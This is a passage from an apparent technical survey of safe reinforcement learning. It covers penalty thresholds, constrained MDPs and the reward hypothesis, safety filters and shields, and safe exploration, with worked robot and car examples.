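A large enough penalty exists in any finite MDP that has a policy with no chance of failure. Let $J_{\text{safe}}$ be the best return of such a policy. For a policy $\pi$ that can fail, let $J(\pi)$ be its return without penalties and $F(\pi)$ its expected discounted number of failures. Its score with the penalty is $J(\pi) - P\,F(\pi)$, which is below $J_{\text{safe}}$ if

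$$P > \frac{J(\pi) - J_{\text{safe}}}{F(\pi)}.$$

There are only finitely many policies that never randomise, so the largest of these ratios is finite, and any penalty above it makes every optimal policy safe. For the car at $\gamma = 0.5$, the difference in return is 1.33 and $F$ is $0.2/0.6 = 0.33$, so the ratio is again 4. If each failure has a cost of 1, the largest ratio is also the shadow price just above a budget of zero. This shadow price is therefore finite in a finite MDP, even though Slater's condition fails at a budget of zero, but it can be very large if a policy gains a lot of reward from a tiny risk.

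With infinitely many actions, no penalty may be large enough to make the safe policy the best one. Suppose the car can choose any extra speed $x$ between 0 and 1, for a reward of $1 + x$ and a crash probability of $x^2$. A small $x$ adds $x$ to the reward but only $x^2$ to the crash probability, so some speeding is worthwhile however large the penalty. At $\gamma = 0.5$ and $P = 99$, the best choice is $x \approx 0.005$, with a crash probability of about 1 in 40,000 per step. A larger penalty would lower the best $x$ and make crashes rarer.

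### How large a penalty is enough?

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that a finite penalty is enough for a large class of problems, including those with continuous states and actions. The proof assumes bounded rewards and deterministic dynamics, meaning each action has exactly one possible result. It also assumes that an agent in a doomed state, from which it can no longer avoid failure, fails within $T_f$ steps whatever it does. These assumptions rule out the speeding car above, whose risk could shrink towards zero.

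Under these assumptions, every optimal policy for the penalised problem is both safe and the best safe policy if the penalty exceeds

$$p^* = \frac{1}{\gamma^{T_f}}\left[R_{U}\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T_f+1}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{R_{\text{out}} - R_{\text{in}}}{\gamma} - V_{\min}\right].$$

$R_U$ is the highest reward available in a doomed state, so the first term in the brackets bounds the reward the agent can collect before it fails. $R_{\text{out}}$ is the highest reward for a step that leads to a doomed state, and $R_{\text{in}}$ is the lowest reward for a step that keeps the agent out of one. $V_{\min}$ is the best safe policy's lowest return from any state where safety is still possible. The factor $1/\gamma^{T_f}$ offsets the discounting of a penalty that arrives late.

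That factor grows exponentially with the delay. In one of their examples, a robot on a shelf loses 1 per unit of time until it reaches the far end. If it drives off the ledge instead, it gains 1 per unit of time while it falls, then breaks when it hits the ground. Crossing the shelf takes 5 units, and discounting shrinks rewards by a factor of $e$, about 2.7, per unit. For crossing to be the better choice, the penalty for breaking must exceed about 4.4 if the fall lasts 1 unit, and about 295 if it lasts 5.

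More patience reduces the required penalty only up to a point. With a fall of 1 unit, the threshold is about 59 for a very short-sighted robot, whose rewards shrink by the same factor every 0.2 units. The threshold is 4.4 in the original example and 5.4 when rewards take 10 units to shrink by that factor. A patient robot gives more weight to the penalty, but also to the long unpleasant drive across the shelf. Massiani and colleagues advise designers to penalise the first failure when one leads to another.

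The threshold also depends on the reward the designer chooses for the task. Massiani and colleagues simulated a simplified satellite that must reach a fixed orbit without hitting the planet or drifting out of radio range. With a reward of 1 at the target and 0 elsewhere, no penalty was strictly necessary, because the satellite could reach the target from every state in which it could still avoid failure. A second reward gave 1 for being near the target altitude at any speed, including speeds at which the satellite could no longer avoid failure, and required a penalty of 111. A third reward discouraged high speeds and thruster use, which made some safe states unattractive, and required a penalty of 136.

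A penalty above the threshold does no harm in theory, but Massiani and colleagues acknowledge that in practice a huge one can hinder exploration and make the problem hard to solve numerically. They also leave open whether a finite penalty is enough when a neural network represents the policy or its values. Their theorem doesn't cover the car with a 20% crash chance, because the car's dynamics are random, but the argument for finite MDPs does.

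In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) allow random dynamics and look for a penalty that works for any other task rewards between $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$. Their tasks are undiscounted and end when the agent reaches a terminal state. They call a policy safe if, from every starting state, it has the lowest achievable probability of ending in an unsafe state. This definition is useful when some risk is unavoidable, but a "safe" policy may then often end in an unsafe state.

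They set the reward for entering an unsafe state to a value they call the Minmax penalty:

$$\bar{R} = \min\left\{R_{\min},\ (R_{\min} - R_{\max})\,\frac{D}{C}\right\}.$$

The diameter $D$ is the longest expected time to reach a terminal state, taken over all starting states and all policies that are certain to finish. The reward at stake is at most $D$ times the range of rewards. The controllability $C$ measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of ending safely. Each pair of policies is compared at the starting state where their chances differ most, and $C$ is the smallest of these differences over all pairs. If the smallest difference is 20 percentage points, $C$ is 0.2, and the penalty must be five times as large as in a deterministic task with the same diameter.

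In one of their examples, an agent loses 1 at each step and can finish in one step at an unsafe state or in two steps at the goal. Without a special penalty for failing, the agent does best by going to the unsafe state, because it loses less reward that way. Here $D$ is 2 and $C$ is 1, so the formula gives −2. Any reward below −2 for failing makes the agent go to the goal.

The formula doesn't always give the smallest penalty that works, although the paper claims it does. Suppose the agent takes a single step, either to an unsafe end or to a safe one with a reward between −1 and 1. $D$ and $C$ are both 1, so the formula gives −2, but a reward of −1.5 for failing is already worse than any safe outcome. The definition of $C$ also needs correcting, because taken literally it makes $C$ zero whenever two different policies are equally safe, such as two harmless routes through a maze. If one ignores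 such pairs, the Minmax penalty is best understood as sufficient, though it may be larger than necessary.

$D$ and $C$ are hard to measure in a large environment. Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore have the agent estimate the penalty while it learns, as the lowest value it has estimated for any state minus the highest. Each time the agent enters an unsafe state, it receives this estimate instead of the usual reward, or the lowest reward seen so far if that is lower.

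### When the limit allows some risk

These penalties work because the designer wants as little failure as possible. An expected-cost budget may require an intermediate amount of risk, and then a fixed penalty can fail. For example, no fixed penalty per unit of cost makes the three-speed robot choose the 60:40 mix that its budget of 3 requires. If the penalty equals the shadow price of 1.4, always driving at medium speed scores as well as the mix but has a cost of 5. At any other penalty, the mix isn't optimal.

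The same problem arises whenever the best safe policy must randomise, because any reward that makes a randomised policy optimal also makes some policy that never randomises optimal. Massiani and colleagues use this fact to explain why their theorem does not extend beyond zero risk. In their example, the best policy under a risk limit takes an unsafe action with a probability of about 10%. The only penalty that makes 10% optimal makes every other probability equally good.

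*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* has an example in which the best action also depends on where other runs begin. An agent on the left can stay for a reward of 0 or move right for a reward of 1. Moving right also gives −1 in a second signal, whose expected total must be at least zero. An agent already on the right gets 1 in both signals. The discount factor is 0, so only the first step counts.

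Suppose 80% of runs start on the left. If the agent always moved from there, the second signal would average $-0.8 + 0.2 = -0.6$, which breaks the constraint. The best allowed policy stays on the left with probability 75%, which brings that average to zero and gives a return of 0.4. If only 60% of runs start on the left, the agent needs to stay with probability one third. In an ordinary MDP, by contrast, an action that is best in a state is best there regardless of where runs start.

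#### An agent that must divide its time

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) show in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that randomness isn't essential to the problem. In their example, which uses long-run averages instead of discounted totals, a robot monitors two regions, $R_1$ and $R_2$. From its base, $R_0$, it must go to one of the regions at the next step. From a region, it can stay or return to base. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and should otherwise spend as much time as possible at base.

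The best possible result is to spend one third of the time in each place. A robot that chooses between its two available actions with equal probability achieves this. A robot that never randomises can also achieve it if it remembers where it has been. It can visit base, spend two steps in $R_1$, return to base, spend two steps in $R_2$, and repeat.

We can replace the two requirements with a reward of 1 per step at base, $\lambda_1$ per step in $R_1$ and $\lambda_2$ per step in $R_2$. If both weights are below 1, the robot does best to be at base every other step, which leaves only half its time for the two regions, and they need two thirds. If the larger weight is above 1, the robot does best to settle in a region with that weight and never return to base. If one weight is 1 and the other is lower, the robot has no reason to visit the region with the lower weight. The required policy is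 optimal only when both weights are 1, but then every other policy is optimal too, because every step gives a reward of 1.

#### Searching for weights in practice

Good weights can be hard to find even if they exist. Roy and colleagues trained agents to reach a goal in a simple video-game arena while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and avoiding running out of energy 99% of the time. They gave each requirement a penalty weight and tried seven values for each weight, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward. For each setting, they trained one agent for 3 million steps and then tested it for 1,000 episodes.

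All seven agents met the marker requirement when it was the only one, and many also did well at the task. With the lava requirement added, only 2 of 49 settings met both requirements and did well at the task. With all three requirements, none of the 343 settings met them all and did well.

The search could have missed weights that work, because the grid was coarse and a good combination could have failed through bad luck in its only training run. But trial and error quickly becomes impractical, since each new requirement multiplies the number of settings by seven. Roy and colleagues argue that even if a suitable reward exists, it may be too complicated for a designer to write. Like Ray and colleagues, they prefer to set limits and let the training algorithm adjust the weights.

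### Weights that change while the agent acts

Adjusting the weights during training doesn't solve the monitoring problem, because whenever training stops, the resulting policy is for one particular set of weights. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues keep changing the weights after training. They treat the weights as part of the state, so the agent learns how to act for every combination of position and weights. Learning this is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, since the weights stay fixed within each training run.

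When the trained agent is in use, it updates each weight after every epoch, which is a fixed number of steps:

$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \max\big\{0,\ \lambda_i - \eta\,(\bar{r}_i - c_i)\big\}.$$

Here $\bar{r}_i$ is the share of the epoch that the robot spent in region $i$, $c_i$ is the required share, and $\eta$ is a step size. The weight $\lambda_i$ tracks how far the robot is behind the requirement for region $i$. With $\eta = 0.5$ and a requirement of one third, an epoch with no time in $R_1$ raises $\lambda_1$ by 1/6, and an epoch spent entirely there lowers it by 1/3. Two epochs outside $R_1$ therefore balance one epoch inside it, which keeps the long-run share at one third.

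Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the resulting behaviour meets every requirement in the long run with probability one, and that its average reward falls short of the best possible by at most an amount proportional to $\eta$. The proof assumes that rewards are bounded, that some policy exceeds every requirement, and that the average rewards in each epoch are unbiased estimates of the long-run averages. In a larger simulation, a robot had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions, and it met all four requirements in each of 100 runs.

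This works well for requirements about how an agent divides its time, but it protects less against accidents. It guarantees only a long-run average, so the agent may break the limit badly during any one epoch. For example, a taxi could drive recklessly until its collisions raised the weight on safety, then drive carefully until the average recovered. It would meet an average collision limit, but its later caution would not undo the harm to the people it had already hit.

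### Is every goal a reward?

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that we can think of every goal as maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward. In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári argues that constrained problems challenge this view because they are easy to state and common in practice, but combining their signals into one reward generally doesn't solve them. He concludes that the hypothesis is limiting for problems with such constraints.

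In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) reply by working out which goals the hypothesis covers. They represent a goal as a ranking of histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and of lotteries that produce different histories with given probabilities. They prove that a reward and a discount factor, which may vary from step to step, can express the ranking if and only if it satisfies five axioms. Four are the standard axioms of expected utility theory, including completeness, which requires the ranking to compare every pair of lotteries, and transitivity, which rules out preferences that go in circles. The fifth, which concerns time, requires that putting the same step in front of two lotteries scales the strength of preference between them by the discount factor for that step.

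Constrained goals can violate the remaining two axioms, independence and continuity. Independence requires that if you prefer $A$ to $B$, you also prefer a mixture of $A$ and $C$ to the same mixture of $B$ and $C$. Bowling and colleagues give a small abstract counterexample, and the taxi from earlier sections provides another. With a budget of 0.1 expected collisions a day, careful driving ranks above reckless driving, because only careful driving meets the budget. Suppose each is then mixed with careful driving, which gets a three-quarters share. The first mixture is still careful driving, which earns 50. The second is reckless on one day in four, so it earns 57.5 and just meets the budget. The second mixture therefore ranks above the first, which violates independence.

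Continuity requires that if $A$ is better than $B$ and $B$ is better than $C$, some mixture of $A$ and $C$ is exactly as good as $B$. Let $A$ be driving recklessly one day in four, $B$ driving carefully every day, and $C$ driving recklessly every day. $A$ already uses the whole budget, so adding any share of $C$ exceeds the budget and makes the mixture worse than $B$. Since $A$ alone is better than $B$, no mixture is exactly as good as $B$, and continuity fails.

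Szepesvári agrees with Bowling and colleagues on the mathematics, but they disagree about whether a goal that violates these axioms should count against the hypothesis. Someone who regards the axioms as requirements of rationality can call an expected-cost budget a badly formed goal, since it accepts a reckless day only because other days are careful. But many real rules have this form. For example, a limit on a factory's average emissions lets it emit more on one day if it emits less on others, and few people would call that irrational. The reply makes the hypothesis precise, but it doesn't give the designer of the three-speed robot a reward that selects the 60:40 mix.

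Suppose a designer who requires zero risk ranks policies by their probability of failure and uses reward only to break ties. This ranking satisfies independence but violates continuity, because no gain in reward makes up for even a tiny extra risk. A finite penalty can still make the right policy the best one in a particular environment, because it only has to put that policy first among those available there, while the axioms concern the ranking of all lotteries. At $\gamma = 0.5$, for example, a crash penalty above 4 was enough to make slow driving the best policy.

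Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks*, apply a stricter test, in which a single reward must rank all policies in the same order as the constrained goal. They prove that no reward based only on the current state and action can do this for a goal with a constraint, except in degenerate cases, such as when all policies or none meet the constraint, or when the two signals already rank all policies the same way.

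If the reward only has to rank the right policy first, a suitable reward exists for any policy that depends only on the current state and never randomises. For example, a designer could give a reward of 1 for each action that the policy would take and 0 for any other. But this requires knowing the best safe policy in advance.

Skalse and Abate prefer the stricter test because training in complex environments rarely finds the optimal policy, so the ranking of imperfect policies also matters. In the car example at $\gamma = 0.5$, a penalty of 5 correctly ranks slow driving first, with a score of 2. But fast driving scores 1.7, while a parked car, which is perfectly safe, scores 0. If training failed to find slow driving and only the other two policies were available, it would produce the one that crashes.

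## Does blocking unsafe actions lose more reward than safety requires?

A designer can penalize unsafe actions or block them. A safety filter, also called a shield, checks each action the agent proposes and replaces it if it is unsafe. If the filter never lets an unsafe action through, the agent can earn at most the expected reward of the best safe policy. It may earn less if the filter also blocks safe actions or makes good policies harder to learn.

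### From a filter to a filtered environment

At each step, the agent proposes an action $a$ in its current state $s$. The filter checks whether every state that could follow lies in $\Omega^*$, the largest set of states in which the agent can stay safe forever. If so, the agent carries out the action. Otherwise, the filter substitutes an action from $\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)$, the set of safe actions in that state. The agent receives the reward for the action it carries out, even if it proposed a different one.

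Oh and colleagues call a filter $\phi$ perfect if, in every state $s$ of $\Omega^*$,

$$\phi(s,a) \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s) \ \text{ for every } a, \qquad \phi(s,a) = a \ \text{ for every } a \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s).$$

The first condition keeps the agent safe, and the second stops the filter from changing actions that were already safe.

When the car is approaching a wall at speed 4 and a distance of 12, accelerating is the only unsafe action. A perfect filter might replace accelerating with holding the speed. A driver who didn't know about the filter would conclude that the accelerator does nothing at this point on the track.

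Oh and his co-authors treat the filter this way, as part of the environment. Their filtered MDP has the states in $\Omega^*$, all the original actions, transition probabilities $P(\cdot \mid s, \phi(s,a))$ and rewards $r(s, \phi(s,a))$. It is an ordinary MDP in which no action can lead to failure, so any standard algorithm can train in it without being given the safety condition.

### Why the best filtered policy is the best safe policy

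The theorem of Oh and his co-authors has three parts. First, an agent that starts in $\Omega^*$ and trains with a perfect filter never fails, even early in training. Second, an algorithm that converges on ordinary discounted MDPs also converges on the filtered one if its usual conditions, such as trying enough different actions, still hold there. Third, as described earlier, a nearly optimal policy in the filtered MDP earns nearly the safe optimum when run through the same filter.

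The proof of the third part compares two ways of choosing the best action. Suppose that $V(s')$ is the value of each possible next state. The agent in the filtered MDP can propose anything, while an agent in the original MDP must choose a safe action for itself. Their best choices are worth the same:

$$\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \Big\{ r(s,\phi(s,a)) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s') \mid s,\phi(s,a)\big] \Big\} = \max_{b \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)} \Big\{ r(s,b) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s') \mid s,b\big] \Big\}.$$

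The first condition on the filter ensures that $\phi(s,a)$ is always a safe action, and the second ensures that every safe action equals $\phi(s,a)$ for some $a$. Both sides therefore take the maximum over the same set of actions.

Each side is a rule for updating estimates of $V$. One update shrinks the largest difference between any two sets of estimates to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size, so the rule leaves only one $V$ unchanged. Since the two rules are identical, the filtered MDP and the safety-constrained one have the same optimal values. A policy also earns the same return in the filtered MDP as in the original MDP with the filter on, because the agent carries out the same actions in both.

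These comparisons measure a filtered agent against the best safe policy, not the unrestricted optimum. Oh and colleagues write in their abstract that the perceived trade-off between safety and performance "is not inherent". That is true of the filter, but requiring safety can itself reduce the reward an agent can achieve.

To avoid losing more reward than safety requires, the agent must also train with the filter on. The delivery robot could earn 10 by crossing a railway line it must never enter, or 1 by staying on its own side. If it trains without a filter, it learns to head for the crossing. A filter added afterwards stops it at the line, where it may keep trying to cross and earn nothing. It then loses 10, although safety requires losing only 9, because it didn't learn to earn the 1 available on its own side.

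### An earlier result with random replacements

Hunt and colleagues had proved much the same result in 2020. They wrap the environment in a safety check that replaces each unsafe action with a safe one chosen uniformly at random. Every safe policy has the same transitions and expected rewards in the wrapped environment as in the original. Every policy in the wrapped environment also matches a safe policy in the original, the one that divides the probability of unsafe actions equally among the safe ones. The best policy in the wrapped environment therefore earns the same expected reward as the best safe policy in the original.

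Hunt and his co-authors choose replacements at random to give the agent a reason to stop proposing unsafe actions. If the car's filter always replaces accelerating with holding the speed, the two proposals are equally good and the agent has no reason to prefer either. Hunt and his co-authors expect random replacements to discourage unsafe proposals because the results vary more. The average result is also worse. If holding the speed is worth 10, braking is worth 8 and each replacement is equally likely, proposing to accelerate is worth 9 on average, so the agent does better by proposing to hold the speed.

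Oh and his co-authors describe their optimality result as the first of its kind, and object that the earlier work doesn't identify the largest safe set. The objection applies to Hunt and his co-authors, who prove optimality only among policies that their safety check accepts. If the check rejects harmless actions, their theorem still holds, but the policy it describes may earn less reward than the best safe policy. Both papers nevertheless make the same central argument.

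Hunt and his co-authors tested their method on images, using an object detector to locate hazards and a formally verified rule to classify actions. They compared it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm, in four environments. Their agent took no unsafe actions, while PPO took between 3,733 and 13,983 during training. In a cruise-control task, their agent's median final reward was 967, against 529 for PPO. In the other three environments, the rewards were nearly equal.

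One of those three was a cleaning task in which hitting an obstacle creates new messes that the agent earns reward for removing. The best policy in this task is unsafe, but PPO still scored lower (−0.25) than the wrapped agent (−0.225). Hunt and his co-authors report that both agents struggled to learn the task, so these scores are weak evidence of how much reward an agent loses there by staying safe.

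### A filtered car in Safety Gymnasium

Oh and his co-authors tested their theorem in Safety Gymnasium, a successor to the Safety Gym benchmark, with a simulated two-wheeled car. In the Goal task, the car drives to a fixed target without hitting four pillars or crossing a square wall. In the Circle task, it earns reward for driving fast along a circle and must stay inside a wall. They ran each method with five random seeds, for 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle.

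The study compared two filters that both rely on a fallback policy trained to keep the car safe. The value-based filter switches to the fallback when a neural network's estimate of the car's safety is too low. The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy. It accepts the action only if the simulated car comes almost to a stop without a violation, since a stationary car is known to be safe.

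The rollout-based filter had no violations on either task. The value-based filter had some because its estimates contain errors, but it had fewer than either baseline. CPO had more violations than SAC on Goal but fewer on Circle.

On Goal, both filtered agents finished with nearly the same return, which matched or exceeded SAC's. CPO was far behind at 100,000 steps but reached a similar return with more training. On Circle, the agent with the rollout-based filter earned significantly more than both SAC and the agent with the value-based filter. CPO eventually reached about the same return as SAC and the value-based agent.

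These results don't show that a filter can raise the best possible return. SAC's episodes ended at the first violation, so SAC also had a reason to avoid violations. On Circle, a SAC agent that drove exactly like the agent with the rollout-based filter would have earned the same return without violating the constraint. SAC's lower score therefore came either from imperfect training or from lacking the information that the filter gained by simulating ahead.

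The tasks are also a weak test of the theorem. The circle lies inside the wall, and on Goal a short route often avoids the pillars, so the best policy overall may already be safe or nearly so. A task like the railway crossing, where the best safe policy earns much less than the best unrestricted one, would show much more clearly how much reward a filtered agent loses.

The count of zero violations covers only task training. The researchers first trained the safety policy behind both filters for 2 million steps, twenty times the number allotted to Goal. They need to do this only once for any number of tasks with the same dynamics and failure conditions, but it still counts toward the total training effort. The comparison with CPO is also uneven, because CPO's policy network had hidden layers of 64 units, while the other methods' networks had layers of 256.

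### Filters that block too much

Perfect filters are rare outside small problems. Oh and his co-authors note that the standard method for computing the largest safe set does not scale beyond six continuous state dimensions. Their car's sensor readings have 40 dimensions in the Circle task and 72 in the Goal task. Engineers therefore often use a smaller safe set that they can verify.

Suppose the delivery robot can also earn 6 by taking a road beside the railway. This road is safe, so the safe optimum is now 6. A cautious filter that keeps the robot well away from the railway blocks both the crossing and the road, so the robot earns only 1. Requiring safety lowers the best return by 4, and the filter's caution lowers it by another 5. The proof above still works if the cautious filter's safe set replaces $\Omega^*$, but it then guarantees only the best return within that smaller set.

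Some caution is unavoidable when the agent's information is poor. One of the rules that Hunt and his co-authors verify lets a vehicle hold its speed $v$ for the next $T$ seconds only if its distance to an obstacle is more than

$$\epsilon + vT + \frac{v^2}{2B},$$

where $B$ is its braking rate and $\epsilon$ allows for errors in locating the obstacle. At 10 metres per second, with $T = 1$ second and $B = 5$ metres per second squared, the vehicle needs 20 metres plus $\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is 5 metres, the filter blocks many actions that would have been harmless. But a vehicle that can't locate the obstacle more precisely has no way to tell which ones they are.

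A neural filter can block useful actions by underestimating their safety, or let unsafe actions through by overestimating it. An agent that takes unsafe actions may even earn more than the best safe policy. Oh and his co-authors tried several thresholds for their value-based filter and kept the one with the highest return and fewest violations, so the filter's results also reflect that search.

### Different proposals, same action

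Even a perfect filter can make learning harder. Many filters for continuous actions replace an unsafe action with the closest safe one, a method called action projection. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2026) study a side effect they call action aliasing, in which many different proposed actions lead to the same final action.

Suppose an agent chooses a throttle setting between −1 and 1, and settings up to 0.3 are safe. The best setting is 0.1, and any other setting $u$ loses $(u-0.1)^2$ in reward. If the agent proposes 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, the filter changes the setting to 0.3, and the agent loses 0.04 each time. An algorithm that improves its policy by small steps therefore gets no signal to change a proposal of 0.8, even though the filter would allow 0.1. With several action dimensions, the agent loses this signal only in the directions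 that the projection removes.

A designer can treat the projection as part of the environment, as Oh and Hunt do, or build it into the policy and compute how changes in the proposal affect the final action. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same either way. The training updates are also identical for some algorithms with randomised policies, including A2C, but learning can differ greatly between the two designs when the policy is deterministic.

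Aliasing, where several proposals lead to the same action, tends to do more harm when the projection is inside the policy. The projection's derivative is zero in the blocked directions, so the policy gets no learning signal there. If the projection is in the environment instead, the signal depends on a neural network's estimate of how good each proposal is. A perfect estimate would be flat across aliased proposals, but errors in the estimate may give it a slope in a useful direction.

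Markgraf and her co-authors tested this with TD3, an algorithm with deterministic policies, on four tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor, steering a point robot around obstacles, and managing a building's battery and heat pump. They also tried remedies that penalise the distance between the proposed action and the safe one. The table gives mean returns, and values closer to zero are better.

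| Task | Filter in environment | With best penalty | Filter in policy | With best remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 |
| Energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −12.6 |

The four agents in each row use the same filter, so they have the same safe optimum, and the differences between them come from training. On the quadrotor task, for example, moving the filter into the policy lowered the mean return by about 17, and a good remedy more than made up for the drop. The results varied widely between runs, and the remedy columns show the best of several settings, so they overstate how well the remedies typically do. Building the filter into the policy took roughly 4 to 12 times as much computing time.

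In principle, penalising unsafe proposals doesn't lower the best achievable return, because an agent can avoid the penalty by proposing the action the filter would have chosen anyway. But a randomised policy can't always do this. In the navigation task, the best safe action usually lies at the edge of the safe set, so a policy that varies its actions around that edge will keep proposing unsafe ones. This may be why penalties lowered A2C's mean return there, from −19.5 without a penalty to −22.0 with the lightest one and −56.1 with the heaviest.

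### Shields that allow some risk

If the safety condition tolerates some harm, a filter that blocks every harmful action is too strict. The three-speed robot with a cost budget of 3 could earn 14.2 by mixing slow and medium driving. A filter that blocked every action with a cost would force it to drive slowly and earn 10, losing 4.2 more reward than the budget requires.

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, design a shield for a limit $p$ on the undiscounted probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. They add a number $q$ to the agent's state, which is the largest probability of failure it may still incur. It starts at $p$. Whenever the agent acts, it also assigns a new allowance $q(s')$ to each possible next state, subject to two rules:

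$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,q(s') \le q, \qquad q(s') \ge \beta(s').$$

Here $\beta(s')$ is an upper estimate of the lowest failure probability that any policy could achieve from $s'$. The first rule stops the agent from allowing itself more risk on average than it has left, and the second ensures that it can stay within each allowance. If the agent randomises between actions, the first rule applies to the average over them.

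This solves the earlier puzzle of the two travellers at the junction, because the shield can tell them apart by their allowances. The traveller from town $i$ starts with an allowance of 12.5% and has an even chance of taking a road with a 20% risk. That road uses up $0.5 \times 0.2 = 10\%$, which leaves 2.5%. The allowance at the junction can therefore be at most $2.5\% / 0.5 = 5\%$, so only the safer route is allowed. A traveller who starts at the junction has the full 12.5% and may take the cheaper route, which has a 10% risk.

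Every policy in the shielded environment that depends only on the current state and allowance meets the limit. If $\beta$ is exact, the best of these policies earns the safe optimum. If $\beta$ is an overestimate, the shield blocks more than safety requires, but the lost reward shrinks to zero as the estimate improves, provided that some policy has a failure probability strictly below $p$. If no policy does, even a tiny overestimate could leave the agent with no allowed policy.

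In tests, the shielded agent stayed within its safety limit throughout training. One task was to cross a grid with lava, keeping the probability of falling in below 1%. Each move had a 4% chance of going in the wrong direction. The agent found a safer route and earned nearly the maximum reward of 1, but it took much longer to learn than unshielded PPO, which could head straight for the goal. The method requires a model of the safety-relevant dynamics, though not of the rewards. In a Pacman game, the shield could leave out the coins but still had to cover more than 100,000 states.

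*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) needs no model and limits expected cost instead of failure probability. It learns to estimate the lowest cost that can follow each action. If the agent's proposed mix of actions would exceed its remaining budget, the shield mixes in the safest known action just often enough to bring the expected cost within budget. For example, ignoring discounting, if the budget is 0.5, the proposal costs 0.8 and the safest action costs 0.2, the shield would choose the safest action half the time.

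The paper gives an example in which the best policy chooses between two actions with equal probability and uses exactly its full budget. A hard shield would block one of the actions, so the agent could never find this policy. PROSH is proven to preserve the safe optimum only in deterministic environments. Its safety during training also depends on the accuracy of the learned cost estimates.

### Learning safety and reward together

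A filter that acts only at the edge of the safe set can produce jerky behaviour if the agent keeps trying to leave. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, try to avoid this by removing the separate filter. Their agent learns one value that covers both reward and safety. Leaving out the disturbances that their full method includes, the value satisfies

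$$Q(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\min\{r, g\} + \gamma \min\Big\{ r + \mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big],\ Q^{\text{safe}}_\pi(s,a) \Big\}.$$

Here $r$ is the reward and $g$ is the safety margin, which is negative in failure states. $Q^{\text{safe}}_\pi$ estimates how small the margin will become under the agent's policy, with less weight on distant dangers. The second minimum caps the value of future reward, so a policy that leads to failure can't score well however much reward it collects on the way.

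Rao and colleagues prove that learning converges and claim that the resulting policy maximises task return while staying safe at all times. They report near-zero violations during testing in experiments that approximate the method with neural networks.

The method can miss the safe optimum if the designer scales the safety margin poorly. Suppose a car must choose a lane and stay in it, with $\gamma = 0.9$. The near lane earns 2 per step with a margin of 4, and the far lane earns 1 per step with a margin of 5. Both are perfectly safe, and the near lane returns 20 while the far lane returns 10. But the formula caps their values at 3.8 and 4.6, so the car chooses the far lane and gives up half its return. If the designer multiplies the margins by ten, the caps no longer matter and the car chooses the near lane. Rao and his co-authors include a scaling function to match margins to returns, but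 the designer still has to choose that function well.

Discounting also weakens the safety estimate. If a car's margin is 1 until it crashes and −1 from then on, its safety value at $\gamma = 0.9$ is still positive seven steps before a crash that is certain to happen. Rao et al. therefore interpret a positive value as safe only when $\gamma$ is close to 1.

The full method also assumes that an adversary chooses disturbances to minimise the joint value. Preparing for the worst case is reasonable for preventing crashes, but here the agent does the same for its reward. It may reject a safe route that is usually fast for one that is never very slow, and so collect less reward on average. Oh and his co-authors avoid this loss by guarding against every possible outcome when they define safety, but averaging over outcomes when they calculate reward.

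## What does it cost to stay safe while still learning?

The safe optimum is the best expected return for someone who already knows the environment. A learning agent has to find a policy by acting, and it may cause accidents while it learns. A warehouse robot that trains in a simulator can crash any number of times, provided that its final policy is safe. If it trains among people, every policy it tries must be safe too.

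Requiring safety during training doesn't change which safe policy is best, but it limits the data the agent can collect. The agent may therefore take longer to get close to the best safe policy, or may never get close.

### Safe actions that the agent never tries

Suppose a delivery robot earns a reward of 1 per trip on a road it knows to be safe, and could earn 6 by crossing a bridge. The bridge is strong enough, so the best safe policy earns 6 per trip, the same as the best policy with no safety restriction. But if the robot may only do what it already knows to be safe, and can learn about the bridge only by driving onto it, it will earn 1 per trip forever, which is 5 less than the best safe policy earns.

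The robot can do better if safe experience tells it something about untried actions. As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ACTSAFE*, start with a set of policies that the agent knows to be safe. The agent learns a model of its environment and keeps track of how uncertain the model is. It adds a new policy $\pi$ to the safe set if some policy $\pi'$ already in the set satisfies

$$P_n(\pi') + D(\pi,\pi') \le d.$$

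$P_n(\pi')$ is the highest expected cost of $\pi'$ under any model that still fits the data after $n$ episodes. $D(\pi,\pi')$ limits how much the costs of two similar policies can differ. As the agent collects data, $P_n$ falls and more policies qualify as safe.

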